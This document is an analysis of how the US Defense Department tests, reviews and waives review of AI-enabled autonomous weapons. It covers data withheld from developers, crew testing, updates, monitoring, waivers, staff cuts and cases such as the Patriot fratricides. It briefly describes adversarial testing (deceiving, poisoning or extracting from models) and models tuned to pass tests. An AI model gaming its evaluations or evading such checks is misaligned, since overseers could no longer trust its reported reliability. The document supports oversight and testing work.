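The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains binding procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. It took effect on December 9, 2024, the same day as its parent, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of all systems. Two guidebooks on the earlier, developmental trials are advisory: the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, and the autonomy guidebook of September 2025.

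Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explained in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that instructions and manuals set the department's requirements, and guidebooks add detail. They were already inviting people to work on a second version of the February guidebook. The first version acknowledged that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. It added that developers' frequent changes make it harder to generalise from any one test.

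The manual's most useful rules concern data. Developers train the model on one set of data, tune it with a second, and share a third with the testers. The testers must keep a fourth set that the developers never see. This set must represent real operations, share no examples with the other three, and include new kinds of examples. For the munition, these might be trucks from a country whose roads don't appear in the training pictures. Without a secret set, a company could train its model to pass the test, perhaps unintentionally.

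Testers must also define what makes a test adequate. The Department of Defense's manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where troops will use the system. Testers could use these measures to identify a trial of 3,000 passes over the same 30 trucks. Live-fire testers must try to deceive the model, poison its data and extract information from it. But the manual sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, so each programme has to choose its own.

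The manual also doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The department plans to add both when test procedures mature. If the munition's developers used reinforcement learning to teach it how to search an area, the manual's procedures wouldn't apply to the search software. The directive's general testing duties would, but they are much less detailed.

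### Testing the crew

An operator who approves or supervises attacks is part of the system, so testers have to assess the operator too. The manual requires them to assess whether users can predict what a system will do, and recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends different trials for different roles. If a person approves each attack, testers should concentrate on whether the screen supports an informed decision. If a person only supervises, testers should check that the system raises an alarm when something goes wrong and that the person responds effectively. The guidebook also calls for measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue.

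Suppose the Army adds a data link to its munition and requires an operator to approve every attack. If the model proposes attacking a civilian truck once in 500 encounters, and we assume operators catch 90% of those mistakes, the combined error rate is 1 in 5,000. That assumption may be wrong if the 90% figure comes from trucks in general, because operators may do worse on the trucks the model misidentifies. Both may misidentify a muddy green truck in poor light, for example. If operators catch only half of the model's mistakes, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000.

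To measure how often a crew catches false proposals, testers have to insert some, because an operator might review hundreds of trucks before meeting a natural mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that a crew catches at least 90% of them requires 29 insertions in a row with no misses, which is feasible. But operators who expect false proposals in every exercise will be more alert than a crew in its third week of war, when nearly every proposal has been right. Testers should therefore space the false proposals widely and run some of the trials at the end of long shifts.

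Recent public figures on how often military recognition models make mistakes, or how often crews catch those mistakes, are hard to find. The autonomy guidebook appeared in September 2025, but its only case with numbers dates from 2023 and concerns flight safety. A team was preparing to fly an uncrewed aircraft that was controlled by a neural network and had already passed the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before the flight, experts also carried out a systems-theoretic process analysis.

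In this method, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Next, they look for commands that would be dangerous if given, withheld, mistimed or kept up for too long. Finally, they work out what could cause those commands. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to its flight-test procedures. Some instructions for passing control between the person and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return the aircraft safely to human control might have been unsafe.

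This is good evidence that the usual checks can miss problems between people and software. But it is only one case, and nobody knows how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident. The method also depends on the analysts' skill and doesn't produce a probability. The Army could use it to decide which handovers to test on the munition, but would still need trials with crews to learn how often those handovers go wrong.

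### After each update

Earlier trials don't necessarily count for a retrained model. If the Army updated its model every month and repeated the full test each time, it would need almost 720,000 clean encounters a year. No army is likely to pay for that many live flights, so most retesting has to be automated.

In a regression test, engineers run the new version of a model on the cases used to test the old one and look for anything that has become worse. Suppose testers keep 10,000 difficult recordings of civilian trucks. The old model gets 40 of them wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, but the new model may have corrected 22 old mistakes and added 12 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve fuel tankers, the Army's munition may have become more dangerous near a refinery even though its average score improved. Testers should therefore report the new mistakes separately.

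A regression test can only check the recordings in its collection. If developers see the results every month, they will adjust the model to those recordings, and its score will rise faster than its performance in the field. The Department of Defense's manual addresses part of this problem by requiring testers to withhold their independent data and make it more comprehensive over time. Testers should also replace recordings whose details have leaked to the developers.

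Some changes will still need new test flights. Under the directive, these may include changes to the "state transition matrix", which describes how a weapon moves between its operating states. If an update allowed the munition to go straight from searching to attacking, the director of operational testing could order a new trial of the whole weapon.

Learning during operations is even harder to control. According to the autonomy guidebook, a system that keeps learning in the field can "forget" its training for rare but highly important situations. For example, a munition that encountered only military convoys for a month could become worse at recognising an ambulance. The simplest protection is to freeze the model between approved updates, but the system then adapts more slowly to new enemy tricks.

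### Watching weapons in service

Testers cannot find every rare failure before fielding. The Defense Science Board called variations in a deployed system's trustworthiness "inevitable" in 2016, and the autonomy guidebook now recommends continued testing and monitoring after a military accepts a weapon. The Department of Defense's manual requires programmes to plan for this. Testers must help detect "data drift", which occurs when the scenes a model encounters have come to differ from those it was trained on, and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if a new version behaves badly.

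Monitoring would work poorly for the Army's original munition. It has no data link and destroys itself, so often nobody would know which truck it had hit. A lack of reported mistakes would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Accidents go unreported even in peacetime. Kalra and Paddock cited an estimate that American figures miss about 25% of road injuries and 60% of crashes. The Army could learn more by adding a transmitter that sends the last few pictures before impact, or by regularly flying the current model over the battlefield on an unarmed drone.

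Monitoring also reveals some faults too late, because the Army would learn about a mistaken attack only after it had probably killed someone. Data from service can justify keeping, changing or withdrawing a weapon, but they are a poor reason to field one that testers could have examined more thoroughly first.

### What the working group should see

The directive doesn't specify how test results should appear in the package that the working group prepares for senior officials. One possible form is the claims-based assurance that Jin and Kapusta (2025) proposed for AI in the department, which resembles a safety case. The main claim would be that the munition meets the Army's limit in the conditions where crews will use it. The evidence might look like this invented example:

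| Condition | Civilian trucks encountered | Mistakes | Highest error rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 60,000 | 0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Dust | 3,000 | 1 | 1 in 630 |
| Dusk | 300 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Trucks under nets | 600 | 3 | 1 in 77 |

A programme office that wanted approval could truthfully report four mistakes in 63,900 encounters, or about 1 in 16,000. That average would hide that the trials support the claim only in clear daylight. The model made no mistakes in 300 encounters at dusk, but that is far too few to show that it meets the limit there.

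The group also needs to know how many kinds of truck the testers used, which software version they flew, who chose the trials and how many earlier versions failed. It should see video of every mistake, because four unrelated errors suggest a different problem from four attacks on the same model of ambulance. Members who understand statistics could then check whether the encounters were close to independent.

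Testers should send their report directly to the group and give the programme office a copy. The office needs to see the results and may have a good explanation for a failure, but it also wants the weapon approved, and if it summarised the report for the group, it would have many chances to leave things out. The director of operational test and evaluation already has a representative in the working group, so this wouldn't need a new committee.

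### Results that should stop a purchase

A military can sometimes approve a weapon for limited use despite a bad test result. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes task-based certification, in which testers certify a system only for the tasks it has shown it can do. Given the invented results above, officials could approve the munition for clear daylight but not for dust or dusk. They would need a way to enforce those limits. A clock can prevent a launch at dusk, but a crew may disagree with the manual's limit on dust.

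The Army should set its limits before the trials, when nobody knows which ones the weapon will miss. The guidebook similarly recommends documenting the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. A reasonable set of rules for refusing to field the munition would include these:

- It arms or attacks outside its permitted area or time even once. Ordinary code controls those limits, so a single failure reveals a fault that engineers can find and correct.
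- The trials don't show that it meets the error limit in any condition where it would be useful. Too few trials should count against the weapon just as too many mistakes do.
- It repeatedly attacks a recognisable kind of protected vehicle, such as an ambulance, even if its average error rate is within the limit.
- Crews can't reliably catch its mistakes, and its safety depends on their doing so.
- Developers had access to the secret test data, or testers couldn't get the software and records they needed. The results are then unreliable, and someone has to repeat the trials.

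The first and third rules apply to single faults, so the Army could correct the fault and test again. The second rule is more likely to end a programme, because a company can't easily make a recognition model ten times more accurate. Officials would then have to narrow the weapon's use, require an operator to select each target, or buy something else.

A company might object that the limit is stricter than anything the Army demands of people. Pilots and artillery observers also mistake civilian trucks for military ones, and a munition that errs once in 5,000 encounters might do better. The objection is fair if the Army has measured how often people make the mistake in the same conditions. The guidebook recommends using human performance as a benchmark but acknowledges that a relevant standard may not exist. The Army could create one by showing observers the same 60,000 trucks, or a random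 sample of them, and counting their mistakes. If the munition did better, officials could reasonably relax the limit for the next purchase but should be reluctant to do so for a weapon that had just failed.

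## What can weaken or bypass the review

A limit on how often a munition may attack the wrong target protects nobody if the Army can field the munition without showing anyone the test results. In the United States, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for a particular weapon. The department's leaders can also cut the staff who check the trials, or treat a reviewer's refusal to approve a weapon as a risk in itself. Most of this requires no new law, because the review is based on the department's own directive.

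### The waiver for urgent military need

According to Basumallik and colleagues, any of the four officials who take part in the senior review can ask for a waiver when there is an urgent military need, and the deputy secretary decides whether to grant it. The Army would therefore have to persuade one of the four to ask on its behalf.

A waiver removes only the requirement for senior approval under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The Army would still have to carry out a legal review, safety engineering and realistic trials, but senior officials would no longer have to confirm that it had done so. If a war began before the Army had tested its munition at dusk or in dust, a waiver would let it send the munition to the front while the trials continued. Its own officers would then be the main check on whether crews used the munition only in clear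 daylight.

There are good reasons to have a waiver. An enemy may introduce a weapon that only a prototype can stop, and officials would be tempted to ignore rules that allowed no exceptions. A careful deputy secretary could attach conditions to the waiver, such as an end date and a requirement to send back pictures from every flight.

Congress has not required any such conditions, but Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any successor to the directive, so the department can't avoid it by reissuing the policy under a new number.

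Two earlier defence laws require other reports.

| Law | What the department must tell the committees | When | What it may not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days of the change | A change in how officials apply the same text |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any with a waiver | Yearly until the end of 2029 | A weapon that a service has wrongly classed as semi-autonomous |
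| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver | An extension of the waiver, or poor test results |

Section 1061 also added legal reviews to the yearly report. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025), Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, called the section a small but critical step but noted that it doesn't limit the scope of waivers. Committee members learn of a waiver only afterwards, and crews could launch many munitions in 30 days.

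Basumallik and colleagues also found that section 1061 does not require a second notice if the deputy secretary extends a waiver beyond its expected end, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly report either. They suggested requiring an update whenever officials extend a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date. Either change would take little work, since the department would only have to write a letter.

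A wider exemption would be harder for Congress to track than a waiver. If the revised directive exempted munitions like the Army's, the department would have to explain the change to the committees only once. After that, it could field any number of such munitions without a waiver, and therefore without a notice under section 1061.

No waiver notice or yearly report appears to have become public by early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the deputy secretary has ever granted a waiver. Calling the notice "unclassified" means only that the committees could discuss it openly.

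### Fewer people to check the trials

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The department's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, though Congress can reject the cut.

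The services' own test agencies run most trials, while the office approves the plans for major programmes, watches the trials and reports to Congress. The cuts matter because the director's staff, unlike the service testers, don't work for the service that wants the weapon. Defenders of the cuts can fairly say that the trials will continue, and that the service testers are already separate from the programme offices that manage the weapons.

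Analysts with twice as many programmes to cover would probably ask fewer questions about each one. An analyst short of time might read only the total in the Army's test data, 60,000 clean encounters, and not notice that they involved the same 30 kinds of truck.

Cheap weapons are the most likely to escape full review. A federal law bars full production of a major weapon until realistic trials are complete, but a small munition may cost too little to count as major. Under the directive, the director approves test plans only for major programmes and others the department has designated for the director's oversight. With half the staff, the director has good reason to keep the number of designated programmes small.

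Senator Jack Reed called the 2025 cuts to the office reckless. A year later, his bill with Chris Coons assigned it twelve testing duties for autonomous weapons and AI but provided no extra staff to carry them out.

### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued three coordinated memos that set an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The main memo, an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), starts from an executive order that makes American dominance in AI national policy. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. "Alignment" could mean how well an AI follows its users' intentions or how far different offices agree. On either reading, officials are expected to accept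 some disorder in return for speed.

That may be a reasonable trade for much of what the strategy covers, such as software that drafts memos, where somebody can correct a mistake. A munition's mistake usually can't be undone, so the balance of risks that suits office software is a poor guide to how long the Army should test a weapon.

The strategy almost certainly did not remove the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that it "apparently removed" it. The requirement is in the directive, and none of the strategy's widely quoted passages on speed, barriers or contracts revokes it. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy on March 26, more than two months after the strategy came out. In June the president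 ordered an update of the directive, which he is unlikely to have done if the department had already dropped the directive's central rule.

Human Rights Watch would have had a better case against the strategy's Barrier Removal Board, which is to meet monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, as described in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The senior review is non-statutory, so under a literal reading of the strategy, the board could excuse a weapon from it without asking the deputy secretary or showing an urgent military need.

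It is unknown whether the department reads the power that way. GovCIO mentions the board alongside obstacles to data sharing and software certification, which suggests that the main concern was computer systems. If the board did waive the review, Congress might not hear of it. Section 1061 covers a waiver "under" the directive, and the department's lawyers could argue that the board had acted under the strategy instead. A court or a committee might reject that argument because Congress plainly wanted to know about such cases, but adding a few words to the law would settle the question.

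The board could not waive anything Congress has written into law, including the duty to notify. This is a practical argument for putting the review itself into statute.

### When a refusal counts as a risk

In autumn 2026 Hegseth applied similar reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo dated September 28, he told reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memo was meant to clear bottlenecks, including safety reviews. A version dated November 5 required officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

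Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, because a safety board that takes four months to answer a two-week question may otherwise never learn what happened at the base waiting for the weapon. But denying approval is sometimes right, and an engineer who finds that a gun could hit airliners near a base will now have to log that finding as a risk to the base. A fair record would also list the weapons that reviewers approved quickly and that later malfunctioned.

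Reviews by lawyers, safety boards and testers matter more for counter-drone weapons than for most others. A supervised gun that defends a base against massed drones is exempt from the senior review, so these are the only checks left.

Other parts of the September memo could make reviews faster and better. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so two boards don't each have to analyse the same jammer from scratch. Officials must also design a single approval process for connecting tested systems to military networks, to cut the wait from months to days or weeks.

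The November version also changed how completed legal reviews reach the department's general counsel. Military organisations now send them through the task force's legal adviser. Under the earlier version, they went through a deputy general counsel for the portfolio managers who run groups of weapons programmes, and that version promised the deputy's help with fielding reviews. The department didn't explain the change. It probably has little effect on the findings, because the reviews are complete before the adviser sees them, but the adviser works for a task force whose job is to speed things up.

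### A command that buys and fights

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. According to Oliverio (2026), *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, it is meant to fix an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. Planners expect it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent reported that its approved mission includes leading the department in autonomous warfare and working with industry to build unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply.

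Special Operations Command is now the only combatant command that does both jobs under the directive. Any other commander who wants a new weapon sends the request through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The new command would also work mainly with the kind of weapon the directive was written to control.

Combining the jobs in one command would give that command a stake in approval at every stage. An officer who had chosen a drone, trained units on it and promised it to a regional commander would find it hard to report that it attacks ambulances. Combining the jobs would also have advantages. The same people would hear crews' complaints and pay for the corrections, and the command could keep one collection of difficult test pictures instead of one for each service.

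The command's legal basis will affect which rules apply to it. The planners wrote that if Congress passed no legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary could then delegate the power to buy weapons without saying who must submit them for review. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth also created a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems in mid-2026. The directive's list of buyers doesn't mention this manager either. One sentence in the revised directive could fix both problems by giving a buyer's duties to anyone with the power to buy.

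The number of reviews may be a bigger problem than their legal basis. The command is supposed to acquire cheap weapons in large numbers and adapt them constantly. If a dozen models each received a substantially different algorithm twice a year, the senior officials would face 24 new cases a year, each requiring two decisions. Unless they approved a process for updates instead of reviewing each one, as Gregory Allen proposed in 2022, the pressure for exemptions and waivers would grow.

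### Limits set by the supplier

When a buyer weakens its own review, a supplier can still refuse to allow certain uses of its product. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tested the limits of such a refusal. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not permit their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

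On February 27, 2026, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court ruled against the company in April. Human Rights Watch noted that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI quickly signed a deal accepting "any lawful use".

The department's position has some merit. A commander can't plan around a product if its maker may object halfway through a mission, and voters can remove a president but not a company's managers. Anthropic also knew little about the weapons in question. The department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon, and only the department would know how such a weapon limited its searches or what its crews could see.

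A lawful use of an autonomous weapon can still be unwise, because the law of war doesn't set a maximum error rate for recognition models. A supplier may know better than anyone how its model fails. If it can't withhold the model, the buyer's reviewers and testers alone must judge the model's reliability, and the department has been cutting the number of testers.

A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard on its own, because it covers only that company's product and the buyer can turn to another company within days. Suppliers would probably contribute more to safety by disclosing evidence. A contract could require the maker of the munition's recognition model to report the conditions in which the model fails, and the Army to include that report in the package for the senior review. The Army would still make the decision, but there would be a record that it had been warned.

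The president's June memorandum may make suppliers less willing to warn about faults in their models. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interpreted it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The White House text is narrower and covers companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. A single honest warning shouldn't meet that standard, but a cautious company might withhold it rather than risk losing a contract.

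The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on modifications helps safety, because a supplier that quietly updated the munition's model would invalidate the Army's test results. But the ban on disabling systems removes a possible safeguard. If a supplier discovered a dangerous fault, it would have to convince the Army to stop using the model.

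### What delay costs

The department argues for speed in response to a real danger. Hegseth called small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time", and drones have repeatedly flown over American bases without permission. If an enemy fields cheap autonomous drones first, a year of careful testing could lead to more deaths than any fault the tests would reveal.

Delay can also lead to civilian deaths. American officials argued in a 2018 white paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting could make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less harmful to bystanders. If the Army's munition makes fewer mistakes than the artillery it replaces, each additional month of testing leaves civilians at greater risk. This argument depends on evidence that the munition is more accurate, which only trials can supply.

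The purchase of armoured trucks for Iraq is a well-known case of harmful delay. In February 2005 Marine commanders urgently asked for almost 1,200 vehicles with hulls shaped to deflect explosions. The department did not make such vehicles its top purchase until May 2007, and by then roadside bombs had killed many hundreds of troops. It then moved quickly and ran many of the tests during production. Some troops later died when the tall vehicles rolled over, but few people thought the department should have waited longer.

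That delay arose mainly because officials disagreed about whether the Marines needed the vehicles and who would pay for them, not because of safety reviews. Anyone who wants to shorten the review of autonomous weapons should first show how much of the delay comes from the review, but the department doesn't appear to have published how long a senior review takes.

Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month, but a further trial would delay it by three months. During that delay, six soldiers would die who could have been saved. If the trial has a 20% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 20 people, it would save four lives on average, so the Army should field the gun now. The trial would be worth the delay only if that chance exceeded 30%. In peacetime, the gun would save nobody, so almost any chance of finding the fault would justify the delay.

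The case for a waiver is therefore strong for a weapon that troops under attack need immediately and weak for one that might be useful in a future war, but the January strategy applies the same urgency to both.

### What haste costs

Accidents can also lose a military its advantage. Senator Gallego, for example, feared the loss of allied bases. His June letter also asked whether allies receive briefings when autonomous weapons are in or passing through their territory. Fielding a drone six months early gains an army little if the drone kills local people and the army loses an airfield as a result.

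Fast targeting with bad information is dangerous even when people approve the attacks. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date, according to NOTUS. Autonomy doesn't appear to have caused that attack, but an autonomous weapon using the same data would have made the same mistake, and no one would have been able to notice children in the yard and stop it.

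The closest precedent is the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose computer classifies incoming objects and can fire at them automatically. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. British investigators found that the classification rules were far too broad for the threat from Iraq, that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery's crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

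Trials before the war had already revealed the problem, but the Army fielded the system without fixing it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, wrote that the trials had exposed misclassified tracks, but that neither the software developers nor the trainers had dealt with them.

A low error rate can also offer little reassurance. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and Patriot units shot down two of them, or about one in 20,000, which happens to match the limit proposed earlier for the Army's munition. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because many sorties never came near a Patriot. But the same units engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so about one in six of their targets was friendly. A weapon that encounters far more friendly objects than enemy ones needs a much lower error rate than its designers might expect.

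Trust in the Patriot broke down about a day after the Tornado's loss, when an American F-16 pilot whose instruments showed a radar locking on to him fired a missile at it and hit a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board later recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot, which meant giving up some of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

To save time and money, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, cut the planned tests of rapid descents by more than half. In April 2000 an Osprey lost lift during a rapid descent in a trial and crashed, killing 19 marines. After a second fatal crash that December, the department grounded the aircraft for about 17 months, corrected several faults and flew the tests it had skipped. The Marines took the Osprey to Iraq in 2007. Cutting the tests had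 led to deaths and saved no time, although later crashes show that the completed tests didn't reveal every problem.

A military that can't wait for full trials can still restrict how troops use a weapon, but orders alone may not be enough. After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. According to Paul Scharre's account of the second shooting, an officer saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers made ready, not realising that the computer was still in automatic mode. The computer fired at the F/A-18 as soon as the launchers were ready. If the deputy secretary waives the review for the Army's munition, any limits on time, area and targets should therefore be in its software, where a crew under pressure can't remove them by mistake.
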